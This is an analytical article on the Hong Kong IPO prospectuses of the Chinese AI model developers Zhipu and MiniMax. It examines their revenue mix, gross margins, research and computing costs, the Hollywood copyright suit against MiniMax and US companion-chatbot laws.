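# What the Zhipu and MiniMax IPO prospectuses disclosed about revenue, losses and cash burn

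## The two companies and how to read their accounts

Zhipu and MiniMax are Chinese developers of large AI models, which power chatbots, coding assistants and video generators. Both went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, with Zhipu's shares beginning to trade on the 8th and MiniMax's on the 9th. Before listing there, a company must publish a prospectus that describes its business and risks and includes several years of accounts. These two prospectuses gave the public its first detailed accounts of companies whose main business is building large AI models. Until then, outsiders had only press reports about private American laboratories and the results of conglomerates such as Alibaba and Google, which report their AI work together with much larger businesses.

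Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Zhipu in 2019. Its shares trade as Knowledge Atlas Technology and it also calls itself Z.ai, but newspapers mostly call it Zhipu, as Chan (2026) did in *Zhipu AI, MiniMax shares to test Hong Kong market as lock-ups end*. Its models are called GLM, for General Language Model. In 2022 it released GLM-130B as open source, so anyone could download and run it. That model has 130 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and GLM-4.5, Zhipu's flagship model of July 2025, has 355 billion. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu and nine subsidiaries on its Entity List, which bars suppliers from selling them controlled American technology without a licence. Zhipu told investors that it had not relied on such technology and expected no material harm.

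Yan Junjie and his colleagues founded MiniMax, the younger of the two companies, in Shanghai around the turn of 2022. From early on, they built models for several media at once. When MiniMax applied to list, its main models were MiniMax-M2 for text and code, Hailuo-02 for video and Speech-02 for voice. It reported around 300 research staff, less than half of the 657 that Zhipu counted in mid-2025. Its parent company is in the Cayman Islands, and its founders hold a class of shares with ten votes each.

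### Chapter 18C: listing without profits

Neither company could have listed by the ordinary route. PwC's *Hong Kong Main Board* (2025) lists the three tests, of which an applicant must pass one:

- profits of HK$35 million in the latest year and HK$45 million over the two years before it;
- revenue of HK$500 million in the latest year and a market value of HK$4 billion;
- revenue of HK$500 million, a market value of HK$2 billion and HK$100 million of positive operating cash flow over three years.

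Zhipu's revenue in 2024 was 312.4 million yuan, or roughly HK$340 million. MiniMax's was US$30.5 million, or about HK$240 million. Both were losing money.

Both companies used Chapter 18C of the Hong Kong exchange's listing rules, a separate route for what the exchange calls specialist technology companies. HKEX, the exchange's operator, proposed the chapter in its *Consultation Paper* of October 2022. The paper says that many such companies are still doing research and have little to sell, and that others fail the ordinary tests because of the nature of their business, even when investors value them highly. It adds that Hong Kong had only 99 specialist technology companies at the time and lagged behind the United States and mainland China. The chapter took effect on 31 March 2023.

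*New HKEX Listing Regime for Specialist Technology Companies Launches 31 March 2023* (2023), by the law firm Charltons, describes the final rules, which divide applicants at HK$250 million of revenue in the latest audited year. A company above that threshold is a "Commercial Company" and one below it is "Pre-Commercial". Zhipu's 2024 revenue was above the threshold. MiniMax's was about HK$12 million below it, so the company applied as Pre-Commercial, though it had paying customers and expected to pass the threshold in 2025. According to PwC, a Pre-Commercial Company must have working capital for 125 per cent of its needs over the next twelve months, against 100 per cent for a Commercial Company. It must also show a credible path to the revenue threshold and, as Charltons notes, warn investors that the company may fail for lack of funds.

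An income statement alone gives little idea of when a company that depends on investors' money might run out of it. HKEX pointed out that early-stage technology companies pay their running costs from share sales and borrowing, so they face a higher risk of collapse if they can't raise more money. It therefore proposed that applicants disclose their cash operating costs and their "burn rate", meaning the cash they use up over a period. Zhipu and MiniMax both published a figure for cash burn, but each chose its own definition.

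### Drafts, prospectuses and the standing of each figure

Each company published its accounts twice within about ten days. After the exchange's hearing on its application, an applicant must put a near-final draft of its prospectus online, known as a post-hearing information pack. Zhipu's appeared on 19 December 2025 and MiniMax's on 21 December, and the prospectuses followed at the end of the month. MiniMax's *Post Hearing Information Pack* opens with a warning that the text may still change materially and that investors should base their decisions on the prospectus alone. The gaps in the two packs concern the offer itself. The companies blacked out the share price, the expected proceeds, the listing costs and the number of months their money would last, but they included the income statements, balance sheets and cash flows.

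The audited accounts are the most reliable figures in the two prospectuses. An accountants' report must normally cover at least three full financial years and, as PwC notes, end no more than six months before the date of the document. The period covered, known as the track record period, runs from 2022 to June 2025 for Zhipu and from 2022 to September 2025 for MiniMax. Both companies also print results for the same months of 2024 beside their latest figures for comparison, and both mark these earlier results as unaudited. Zhipu also estimated, from unaudited management accounts, that its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was more than 60 per cent higher than a year earlier.

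The counts of users, customers and devices are the companies' own and depend heavily on how they define them. MiniMax reported more than 212 million cumulative users of its apps by September 2025. That figure combines registered web accounts with every device on which an app has ever been activated, and the company says it cannot guarantee that each one is a separate person. MiniMax averaged 27.6 million monthly active users in 2025, also counted by device and account. Zhipu's claim to have "empowered" about 80 million phones, computers and vehicles is even less precise, because it doesn't show how often anyone used a model on them.

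The market sizes and rankings come from consultants the companies hired, Frost & Sullivan for Zhipu and CIC for MiniMax. Frost & Sullivan gave Zhipu 6.6 per cent of the Chinese market for large language models in 2024, ranking it second overall and first among independent developers. It put that market at 5.3 billion yuan, but Zhipu's revenue was only 5.9 per cent of that. The 6.6 per cent figure is correct only as a share of the 4.7 billion yuan that institutions spent, which excludes spending by individuals. CIC ranked MiniMax tenth in the world, with 0.3 per cent of a global market of US$10.7 billion. The two rankings cannot be compared, because one covers sales to Chinese institutions and the other covers sales worldwide.

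HKEX does not vouch for the technical claims either. It wrote that it was "not in a position to vet or assess" what applicants say about their technology's capabilities or commercial prospects.

### Down the income statement

An income statement starts with what a company earned and subtracts one kind of cost after another. Suppose an invented company sells access to a model it has built, and has this year:

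| Line | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | Services delivered to customers this year |
| Cost of revenue | −$60 | Computing power and staff needed to serve those customers |
| **Gross profit** | **$40** | |
| Research and development | −$300 | Building new models |
| Selling and marketing | −$50 | Advertising, sales staff |
| Administration | −$30 | Management, legal and office costs |
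| **Operating loss** | **−$340** | |

Revenue differs from cash received. If a customer pays $120 in January for a year's subscription, the company books $10 of revenue a month as it provides the service. MiniMax books subscriptions to its apps this way. For a model installed on a customer's own computers, Zhipu books all the revenue when the customer accepts delivery.

Cost of revenue, which MiniMax labels "cost of sales", is the direct cost of serving customers. What remains after it is gross profit, and gross profit as a share of revenue is the gross margin:

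$$\text{gross margin} = \frac{\text{revenue} - \text{cost of revenue}}{\text{revenue}} = \frac{100 - 60}{100} = 40\%$$

The three lines below gross profit are operating expenses, which the company incurs whether or not it makes another sale. The lines after those cover items such as interest and, for both Zhipu and MiniMax, large charges on shares held by early investors. The net loss is the total after all these items are included.

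An AI developer's gross profit depends heavily on which costs are deducted before it and which after, because the developer pays for computing power both to train a model and to run it. In training, engineers run enormous amounts of data through the model and adjust its parameters bit by bit, which can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Much of this use comes through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model and get the answers back. Use is usually billed by the token, a small piece of text that in English averages about three-quarters of a word. Every token the model reads or writes takes some computation, so the cost of inference rises with use, while the cost of training stays the same however many requests the model later answers.

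The companies record the cost of training as a research expense and the cost of running models for customers as a cost of revenue. MiniMax says its research and development expenses were mainly for cloud services used in training. Zhipu's cost of revenue includes the computing power it buys to provide its services and the wages of the staff who install and maintain models for customers.

A healthy gross margin therefore doesn't show whether sales repay the cost of building the model. The invented company keeps 40 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve its customers. It would need $750 of revenue to cover its $300 of research alone, and $950 to break even, assuming none of its operating expenses grew. A rival that ran someone else's open-source model at the same prices and costs could report the same 40 per cent margin while spending almost nothing on research. The margin does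 show whether an extra sale brings in more than it costs to serve. If the margin is negative, growth in sales makes the loss larger.

MiniMax counted its training costs in the loss of the period in which it incurred them, so a year of heavy training looks bad even if the resulting model, like a new factory, earns money later. Accounting rules allow a company, under strict conditions, to record some development spending as an asset and charge it over later years, but MiniMax's accounts contain no sign of this. Its balance sheet for September 2025 consists of cash, financial investments, money owed to it, leases and a little equipment, with no entry for models. Models also age quickly. Zhipu released GLM-4.5 in July 2025 and its successor GLM-4.6 in September. MiniMax launched M1 in June 2025 and by December was presenting M2 as its latest language model. A developer that has to replace its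 model every few months is paying for training more or less continuously, so it seems reasonable to count that as a running cost.

### Currencies and periods

Zhipu reports in yuan and MiniMax in US dollars. The conversions here and in later sections are only meant to give a sense of size, and use 7.2 yuan to the dollar for the track record period, close to the actual rate in 2024 and the first half of 2025. At that rate, Zhipu's 2024 revenue was about US$43 million, compared with MiniMax's US$30.5 million. Ratios such as gross margin or the loss per dollar of revenue need no conversion, because both figures are in the same currency.

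The harder problem is that the latest accounts in the prospectuses cover different periods, six months for Zhipu and nine for MiniMax. Under the six-month rule, Zhipu's June figures were about to go out of date when it published its prospectus at the end of December, while MiniMax's September figures had three months left. Comparing the revenue totals directly would make MiniMax look stronger than it was relative to Zhipu. Dividing each total by its number of months gives about US$4.4 million a month for Zhipu and US$5.9 million for MiniMax, which is fairer but still misleading, because Zhipu makes more of its sales towards the end of the year. In the first half of 2024 it booked 44.9 million yuan, 14 per cent of its revenue for the whole year. Doubling that figure to estimate the full year would have given less than a third of the actual total. Scaling up MiniMax's first nine months of 2024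 would have given an estimate about 15 per cent too low.

The bunching also distorts ratios. Zhipu's research spending was 19 times its revenue in the first half of 2024 but seven times its revenue over the full year. Full-year 2024 is therefore the best period for comparing the two companies before they listed. For 2025, it is safer to compare each company's part-year figures with its own figures for the same months of 2024.

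## MiniMax from 2023 to September 2025: companion chat, video and model access

Before it listed, MiniMax earned money from its own apps and from selling other companies access to the models that power them. The apps, which it calls AI-native products, brought in 71.1 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2025 but only about a seventh of gross profit, because most users pay nothing and MiniMax pays for the computing power used in every chat or video.

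### What customers pay for

Talkie, called Xingye in its Chinese version, is an app for chatting with virtual characters whose lines are written by a MiniMax model. Basic use of MiniMax's consumer apps is free and supported by advertising, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Sacra lists a $9.99 monthly subscription that removes the advertisements and the limit on messages. Users can also add credits to their accounts to spend on virtual items. KrASIA's *Talkie's global traction puts MiniMax in AI's top tier, but risks loom* mentions a "gacha" system for companion cards, a term taken from Japanese capsule-toy machines, where buyers pay before they know which toy they will get.

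Hailuo AI makes images and short videos from a written description or other input. MiniMax released it in the third quarter of 2024 and has earned no advertising revenue from it. Subscriptions made up 81 per cent of the app's revenue in the first nine months of 2025, and credits made up the rest. MiniMax also has two smaller paid apps. One, also called MiniMax, is an agent that carries out tasks such as coding, research and drafting documents. The other, MiniMax Audio, turns text into speech.

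Customers of the Open Platform build MiniMax's text, video and audio models into their own products through an API. At the end of each month, MiniMax charges customers for the tokens they used. Sacra lists M2.5, a model newer than those in the prospectus, at $0.15 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written. It lists a six-second video clip at $0.10. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, so a customer has to generate a lot of text to run up a large bill. Alibaba has bought API access from MiniMax since 2023.

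The accounts combine this metered business with what MiniMax calls other AI-based enterprise services. MiniMax provides dedicated computing power to some customers and licenses models to others, who run them on their own systems, an arrangement that Zhipu calls on-premise deployment. It usually books revenue from these services all at once when the customer accepts delivery. MiniMax publishes a single revenue figure for both the metered business and these services, so the Open Platform numbers below include some unmetered sales.

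### Revenue by product

The detailed figures come from MiniMax's *Financial Information*, a chapter of its post-hearing pack. In millions of dollars, with small differences due to rounding, they are:

| | 2023 | 2024 | Jan–Sep 2024 | Jan–Sep 2025 | Share, Jan–Sep 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie/Xingye | 0.76 | 19.46 | 13.53 | 18.75 | 35.1% |
| Hailuo AI | – | 2.35 | – | 17.46 | 32.7% |
| MiniMax Audio | – | – | – | 1.05 | 2.0% |
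| MiniMax (agent app) | – | – | – | 0.76 | 1.4% |
| **All apps** | **0.76** | **21.81** | **13.53** | **38.02** | **71.1%** |
| **Open Platform and enterprise services** | **2.70** | **8.72** | **5.93** | **15.42** | **28.9%** |
| **Total** | **3.46** | **30.52** | **19.45** | **53.44** | **100%** |

In 2023 MiniMax mainly sold model access. Its Open Platform and enterprise services brought in 78 per cent of that year's $3.5 million revenue. In 2024 Talkie's revenue grew about 25-fold and reached almost two-thirds of the total.

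MiniMax's revenue for the first nine months of 2025 was $34 million higher than a year earlier. Hailuo, which had earned nothing in the earlier period, accounted for just over half of the increase, the Open Platform for 28 per cent and Talkie for 15 per cent.

Talkie looks even weaker compared with the end of 2024. Subtracting the nine-month figure from the full-year one gives revenue of $5.9 million for the last quarter of 2024. In 2025 the app averaged $6.25 million a quarter, about 5 per cent more. The estimate is a little rough because the nine-month figures for 2024 are unaudited, but it suggests that Talkie's revenue had nearly levelled off by 2025.

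### Users, advertisers and businesses

It would be easy to read "71 per cent from apps" as meaning that consumers paid for 71 per cent of MiniMax's revenue. They didn't, because a large part of Talkie's revenue comes from advertisers. MiniMax breaks its revenue down by method of payment as well as by product, and regrouping those figures by payer gives this, again in millions of dollars:

| Source of the money | 2023 | 2024 | Jan–Sep 2025 |
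|---|---|---|---|
| App users: subscriptions | 0.59 (17.2%) | 5.78 (18.9%) | 22.16 (41.5%) |
| App users: credits | 0.16 (4.7%) | 1.42 (4.7%) | 4.68 (8.7%) |
| Advertising in Talkie/Xingye | – | 14.60 (47.8%) | 11.19 (20.9%) |
| Open Platform and enterprise services | 2.70 (78.1%) | 8.72 (28.6%) | 15.42 (28.9%) |

Payments from users made up less than a quarter of MiniMax's revenue in 2024 and about half in the first nine months of 2025. In 2024 the company was closer to an advertising business than to any other kind. Advertising made up three-quarters of Talkie's revenue that year and still 60 per cent in 2025.

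MiniMax sells the space through a mediation platform, which offers it to several advertising networks and usually fills each slot with the best offer. It books revenue when a user views or clicks on an advertisement, so this income depends on how many people use Talkie, how many advertisements they see and what advertisers will pay. Talkie's average monthly users rose 62 per cent between the two nine-month periods, from 12.4 million to 20.1 million, while advertising revenue rose only 13 per cent. Advertising revenue per monthly user therefore fell by about 30 per cent. Quarterly advertising revenue also fell, from $4.7 million in the last quarter of 2024 to an average of $3.7 million in 2025, though some of that drop may be seasonal, since advertisers tend to spend most before Christmas.

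The growth in revenue from users is more encouraging for MiniMax. Talkie's subscription revenue more than doubled between the two nine-month periods, from $2.9 million to $6.6 million, and Hailuo's rose from zero to $14.1 million.

### Spending per payer

Behind these totals are customers of very different kinds. MiniMax gave the following figures for the first nine months of 2025:

| Product | Payers | Average spending over nine months | Average monthly users |
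|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie/Xingye | 1,390,400 | $5 | 20.1 million |
| Hailuo AI | 311,100 | $56 | 5.6 million |
| MiniMax Audio | 59,800 | $18 | 0.5 million |
| MiniMax (agent app) | 10,300 | $73 | 1.4 million |
| Open Platform | about 2,500 | $6,167 | 16,000 |

For the apps, MiniMax counts as a payer anyone who made at least one payment during the period, whether they bought a few credits once or subscribed from January to September. The payers for the four apps add up to exactly the 1.77 million paying app users that MiniMax reports, so someone who paid for both Talkie and Hailuo is counted twice. The averages are revenue from subscriptions and credits, excluding advertising, divided by the number of payers.

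Talkie's average is about 60 cents a month, well below the $9.99 that Sacra gives as the price of a month's subscription, so few payers can have subscribed for long at that price. Talkie's subscription revenue would cover only about 73,000 people paying $9.99 in each of the nine months, or 5 per cent of its payers. The rest must have subscribed briefly, paid less or bought only credits. Talkie therefore has many people who have paid at some point, but few who pay regularly. Average spending over the nine months also fell from $7 in the same period of 2024, because newer payers spent less.

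Hailuo's paying users spent ten times as much, about $6.24 a month. MiniMax says the video model is for content creators and advertisers, and people who make videos for work probably have more reason to keep paying than people who chat for fun. The prospectus figures can't confirm this because they don't include subscriber renewals.

The Open Platform's average of $6,167 per payer is the segment's total revenue, including licences and dedicated computing pools, divided by the number of accounts that used at least $50 worth of API calls in the period. A typical API customer must therefore spend less than the average, perhaps far less. MiniMax also identifies its platform customers only by account. It asks them for little more than an email address or telephone number, and says it cannot reliably tell a company from an individual developer.

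Even so, by MiniMax's averages, one paying Open Platform account brings in about as much revenue as 1,100 paying Talkie users.

The same average was $14,813 in the first nine months of 2024, so it fell by more than half within a year. MiniMax calls the fall a positive sign, saying it came from smaller customers joining after the first big ones. The other figures largely support this explanation. The number of paying customers rose from about 400 to 2,500, and the segment's revenue rose 160 per cent. MiniMax had officially opened the platform to overseas customers only in the last quarter of 2024, and many of those customers started small. But the average can't show whether the first big customers also spent less than before, which would be a worse sign.

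### The margin on each business

MiniMax reports the gross margin of the apps and of the Open Platform separately, and they are far apart. In the first nine months of 2025, in millions of dollars:

| | Revenue | Cost of sales | Gross profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 38.02 | 36.25 | 1.77 | 4.7% |
| Open Platform and enterprise services | 15.42 | 4.72 | 10.70 | 69.4% |
| Total | 53.44 | 40.96 | 12.48 | 23.3% |

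The share of gross profit that came from the apps follows directly:

$$\frac{1.77}{12.48} \approx 14\%$$

The apps therefore brought in 71 per cent of revenue but only about one-seventh of gross profit, and the Open Platform earned the rest of both. This was still an improvement for the apps. Their gross margin was minus 380 per cent in 2023, when MiniMax spent $3.6 million to serve users who paid it less than $0.8 million, and minus 8.1 per cent in 2024. The Open Platform's gross margin was above 60 per cent throughout.

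The main reason for the gap is free use. Each message to a Talkie character requires a model to run on computing power that MiniMax rents from cloud companies, which costs the same whether or not the user has ever paid. MiniMax's cost of sales includes inference for "real-time interactions through our applications", with no exception for free users. A company could argue instead that free use is a way of finding customers and book its cost as marketing, and it would then report a much better gross margin with the same bills.

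MiniMax does not publish the cost of serving free users, but the number of payers gives an idea of how much they matter. The 1.39 million people who paid for Talkie at some point in the nine months equal 7 per cent of its average monthly users. The share who paid in any one month must have been lower. Across all the apps, with 27.6 million monthly users on average, the accounts work out like this for each user and month:

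- revenue, including advertising: 15.3 cents
- cost of sales: 14.6 cents
- gross profit: 0.7 cents

If users had sent 6 per cent more messages and made 6 per cent more videos without paying more or seeing more advertisements, the cost of the extra computing would have eliminated the apps' gross profit.

Open Platform customers pay according to usage, so revenue and inference costs rise together. A licensed model costs MiniMax even less to serve, because the customer runs it on its own machines. Licences may therefore account for some of the 69.4 per cent margin, so the figure can't be treated as the margin on API calls.

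Commissions to app stores and other sales channels account for little of the difference. MiniMax paid $2.4 million, or about 9 per cent of what app users spent. Apple and Google usually take 15 to 30 per cent of in-app payments, so many customers, probably of Hailuo in particular, must have paid on the web.

Both margins also depend on how MiniMax divides its cloud bill. It runs training and inference on shared computing clusters, and in these nine months it booked $142.4 million of cloud services to training and $38.0 million to inference. Moving just over 1 per cent of the training bill to the apps would have turned their gross profit into a loss. Their 4.7 per cent margin is therefore too thin to show that they had become securely profitable to serve, although nothing suggests that MiniMax divided the bill wrongly.

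MiniMax credits better models and cheaper inference for the rise in the apps' gross margin from minus 23.5 per cent in the first nine months of 2024 to 4.7 per cent a year later. The improvement seems to have come earlier than these figures suggest. Subtracting the nine-month figures from those for the whole of 2024 gives the apps a gross profit of $1.4 million on revenue of $8.3 million in the last quarter, a margin of 17 per cent, which is higher than in the first nine months of 2025. One quarter based on partly unaudited figures is weak evidence, and strong advertising revenue probably raised that quarter's margin, since showing an advertisement takes far less computing than generating a reply. Hailuo could also have lowered the margin in 2025, because video takes much more computing than text, but MiniMax does not give the margin for each app that would confirm this.

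Growth on the Open Platform was therefore worth much more to MiniMax than growth in the apps, which also needed advertising to attract users. The platform has since overtaken the apps. The Standard's *Chinas MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half* reported that it generated 63.4 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026.

### Revenue abroad and the largest customer

MiniMax earned 73.1 per cent of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025. In 2023 the share had been 19 per cent, when most of the money came from Chinese customers of the Open Platform. MiniMax gives this breakdown by place:

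| | 2023 | 2024 | Jan–Sep 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 80.8% | 30.2% | 26.9% |
| Singapore | 0.0% | 37.5% | 24.3% |
| United States | 16.6% | 16.4% | 20.4% |
| Elsewhere | 2.6% | 15.9% | 28.4% |

The apps were more international than the company as a whole. The Open Platform earned $7.8 million overseas, about half of its revenue, and about $7.6 million in mainland China. MiniMax's total mainland revenue was $14.4 million, so the apps earned about $6.8 million there, or 18 per cent of their total. The same calculation for a year earlier gives less than $1 million, so the apps were growing quickly in China too.

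Singapore, a city of about six million people, brought MiniMax more revenue in 2024 than either the United States or mainland China, almost certainly because of advertising. In the first nine months of that year, MiniMax recorded $7.7 million of revenue in Singapore. App users worldwide paid it only $3.6 million in that period, and the Open Platform earned about $0.1 million overseas. Even if all of this had come from Singapore, at least $3.9 million of the Singapore revenue would still have to be advertising. MiniMax says it assigns app revenue by billing address, which for advertising seems to mean the address of the company that buys the space, so the people who saw the advertisements could have been anywhere.

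MiniMax's largest customer supplied 30.9 per cent of its revenue in 2024, or $9.4 million, according to the company. The summary of the post-hearing pack gives neither the customer's name nor its type. The amount is more than the $8.7 million that the Open Platform and enterprise services earned from all their customers together. It is also more than the $7.2 million that app users paid, so the customer can't be an app store passing on their payments. The only other thing MiniMax sold was advertising space, so the customer must have bought at least some of it. It was most likely the mediation platform, in which case it accounted for nearly two-thirds of advertising revenue.

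Dependence on a single buyer eased in 2025. The largest customer in the first nine months paid $7.8 million, or 14.7 per cent of revenue, and the five largest together paid 21.7 per cent, down from 44.1 per cent in 2024. This time the amount would fit within either advertising or Open Platform revenue, so it is unclear which the customer bought. If it was a platform customer, it accounted for half of that segment's revenue, and the other paying accounts averaged about $3,000 each rather than $6,167.

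### The Hollywood studios' lawsuit

On 16 September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in a federal court in California over Hailuo, then the source of about a third of MiniMax's revenue. Their 119-page complaint accuses the company of a "pirated business model", according to TMTPost's *MiniMax Faces Hollywood Lawsuit Amid Rapid Global Expansion, IPO Ambitions*. The studios allege that MiniMax copied their characters to train its systems and made money from videos and images of them. They also say MiniMax ignored letters they sent earlier in the year telling it to stop.

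The studios allege that MiniMax infringed directly by making and displaying pictures of characters they own. They also allege secondary infringement, because MiniMax knew or should have known that its users could make such pictures and benefited when they did. MiniMax denies both claims. It argues that it did not commit the deliberate act that direct liability requires, because Hailuo produces something only when a user asks for it. On the second claim, it says that Hailuo is a general-purpose tool with lawful uses and that MiniMax gains no direct financial benefit from any infringement.

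MiniMax puts the worst case at $75 million. American law allows up to $150,000 for each work when the infringement is wilful, and the complaint lists about 500 registered films and television programmes:

$$500 \times \$150{,}000 = \$75 \text{ million}$$

MiniMax considers that outcome extremely remote. It says courts rarely award the maximum and the 500 registrations cover fewer than 500 separate works, since the same characters appear in many of them. The maximum is more than four times what Hailuo earned in the first nine months of 2025. MiniMax could still have paid it, as it had $1.05 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit at the end of September, before it raised any money from the listing.

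However, the calculation covers only statutory damages. The studios have also asked for their actual losses as an alternative, plus legal fees and an injunction. An order to stop offering Hailuo in its existing form could hurt the business more than the damages. MiniMax thinks such an order is unlikely too. It says that courts in comparable cases prefer to restrict particular outputs, and that the studios' characters are not a meaningful reason why people use or pay for Hailuo. The banks that sponsored the listing agreed after examining the app's monthly users from June to November 2025 and checks of its output.

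In the most recent reported ruling, on 22 May 2026, the court refused to dismiss the case against MiniMax and found both kinds of claim plausible, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026). At this stage a judge generally assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would break the law, so the studios still have to prove them. But the ruling makes MiniMax's view that the claims are "without merit in all material respects" look too confident.

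### Laws on companion chatbots

New US chatbot laws pose a different risk to Talkie. MiniMax names California, New York, Maine and Utah among the states that have passed them. These laws require clear, repeated notices to users and measures to prevent harmful content, especially about self-harm. California's law took effect in January 2026, the month MiniMax listed. It adds protections for minors and lets individuals sue for fixed damages, so a company with many users could face many small claims at once.

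MiniMax told investors that Talkie already complied in all material respects with the laws of Utah, New York and Maine. For California, it was changing the app's interface, notices and safety features, and expected to finish by the end of 2025 at a reasonable cost. It did not expect the laws to have a material effect on its business. The cost of the changes may well be immaterial. The larger uncertainty is whether notices and protections for minors will make people use the app less, which would reduce advertising revenue even if no subscribers left.

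The United States accounted for 20.4 per cent of MiniMax's revenue across all its products in the first nine months of 2025. If American users watched many of the advertisements that MiniMax billed to Singapore, Talkie depends on them more than this share suggests. Talkie also depends on the app stores, which can restrict it faster than a legislature or a court can. Apple had already removed Talkie from its store for a time before MiniMax applied to list, and MiniMax warned investors that complaints about harm to users could lead to further removals or age limits.

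## What both companies spent their money on before listing

Before they listed, Zhipu and MiniMax spent far more on developing new models than on serving customers with the models they already had. Research and development cost Zhipu 7.0 times its revenue in 2024 and MiniMax 6.2 times. The table gives each main cost as a multiple of revenue in the same period, with small differences due to rounding:

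| | Zhipu 2024 | Zhipu Jan–Jun 2024 | Zhipu Jan–Jun 2025 | MiniMax 2024 | MiniMax Jan–Sep 2024 | MiniMax Jan–Sep 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Research and development | 7.0 | 19.1 | 8.4 | 6.2 | 7.1 | 3.4 |
| Selling and marketing | 1.2 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Administration | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| **Total** | **9.1** | **24.0** | **10.9** | **10.4** | **11.3** | **5.3** |

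### Why one research ratio rose and the other fell

Zhipu's research spending rose from 7.0 times revenue in 2024 to 8.4 times in the first half of 2025, while MiniMax's fell from 6.2 times revenue in 2024 to 3.4 times in the first nine months of 2025. Zhipu's ratio rose because the company makes most of its sales in the second half of the year. Compared with the same months of 2024, both companies' ratios more than halved. Zhipu's full-year ratio also fell in 2025, to about 4.4, based on research spending of 3.18 billion yuan (CnTechPost, *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending*, 2026) and revenue of 724 million yuan (Caixin Global, *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion*, 2026).

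Before 2025, the ratio of research spending to revenue rose at Zhipu and fell at MiniMax. Zhipu's climbed from 1.5 in 2022 to 4.2 in 2023 and 7.0 in 2024, as research spending grew 26-fold and revenue a little over fivefold. MiniMax's fell from 20 in 2023 to 6.2 in 2024. Zhipu started with a low ratio because it already had 57 million yuan of revenue in 2022, when it spent only 84 million on research. MiniMax spent $70 million on research in 2023 and had just $3.5 million of revenue, so almost any growth in sales would have lowered its ratio.

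Zhipu spent more on research than MiniMax, and the gap was widening. In 2024 Zhipu spent about $305 million and MiniMax spent $189 million. In the first half of 2025 Zhipu averaged about $37 million a month, 86 per cent more than in the same months of 2024. MiniMax averaged $20 million a month over the first nine months of 2025, up 30 per cent from the same period a year earlier.

### Computing power and researchers

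Most of the research money paid for computing. NueFunnel's *The Numbers OpenAI Won't Show You*, a blog post that cites pages of Zhipu's prospectus, puts computing at 17 per cent of the company's research spending in 2022 and 72 per cent in the first half of 2025. That is about 1.15 billion yuan out of 1.59 billion. At MiniMax the share rose from 39 per cent in 2022 to 79 per cent in the first nine months of 2025. MiniMax breaks down its research spending as follows, in millions of dollars:

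| | 2023 | 2024 | Jan–Sep 2024 | Jan–Sep 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services for training | 47.2 | 140.6 | 103.1 | 142.4 |
| Pay and social insurance | 18.7 | 40.4 | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Share-based pay | 1.8 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Travel, professional fees and other | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| **Total** | **70.0** | **189.0** | **138.7** | **180.3** |

Pay didn't change between the two nine-month periods, and cloud services account for almost all of the increase in the total.

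MiniMax also attributes the fall in its training costs from 530 per cent of revenue to 266.5 per cent between those periods to "improved training efficiency". The ratio doesn't show this, because training costs rose by 38 per cent and the ratio fell only because revenue rose much faster. MiniMax may well have become better at training, since it released new text, video and speech models in 2025 with a small team, but judging that would require looking at the models and the computing used to train each one.

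MiniMax had about 300 researchers. For each one, it spent roughly $10,600 a month on pay and social insurance, or $12,900 including share awards, and about $53,000 a month on training models. These are rough averages because the headcount is a round number.

Zhipu had 657 researchers in June 2025 and spent about $40,000 a month on research computing for each of them. The rest of its research budget came to about 113,000 yuan ($15,700) per researcher per month. Average pay was lower than that, because the figure also includes share awards, depreciation of Zhipu's own equipment and outside services such as data cleaning, so it doesn't show which company paid better. Share awards across the whole company rose from 4 million yuan in the first half of 2024 to 159 million in the first half of 2025, which probably explains much of the increase in administration costs from 51 million to 185 million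 yuan.

Both companies spent much less on computing for customers than on computing for research, but the proportions were very different. Zhipu spent 36 million yuan on computing to serve customers in the first half of 2025, and about 32 times as much on computing for research. MiniMax spent 3.7 times as much on training as on inference. Zhipu mostly sold on-premise deployment, which runs on the customer's own machines, while MiniMax ran its models for more than 27 million monthly app users, most of whom paid nothing.

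### What they rented and what they owned

MiniMax rented its computing power from cloud companies and owned almost no equipment. Its property and equipment were worth $1.1 million in September 2025, about half of it office equipment and the rest improvements to rented offices. Its long-term leases were for office space.

Zhipu rented most of its computing power too, but it also had machines of its own. The company told investors that it had bought and leased computing hardware, so NueFunnel is wrong to write that Zhipu rents all its computing. Depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment over the years of its use, rose from 17 million yuan in 2022 to 64 million in 2023 and 270 million in 2024 on Zhipu's property and equipment. The 2024 figure equals 87 per cent of that year's revenue, though it includes offices as well as computers. Computing therefore took more than the 72 per cent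 of Zhipu's research budget that went on outside services.

MiniMax rented computing power, which spared it from buying chips that might soon be out of date but left it without machines to fall back on if cloud companies raised their prices or ran short of capacity. Zhipu's own equipment gave it some protection against those risks, but it would still bear the cost of that equipment if it cut back on training.

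### Marketing and the claim of organic growth

Zhipu spent 387 million yuan on selling and marketing in 2024, or 124 per cent of its revenue. In the first half of 2025 it spent 209 million, or 109 per cent. The ratio was 26 per cent in 2022, before the company enlarged its sales team and bought more advertising. Spending in the first half of 2025 was 45 per cent higher than a year earlier but 14 per cent lower than in the second half of 2024, so it seems to have levelled off.

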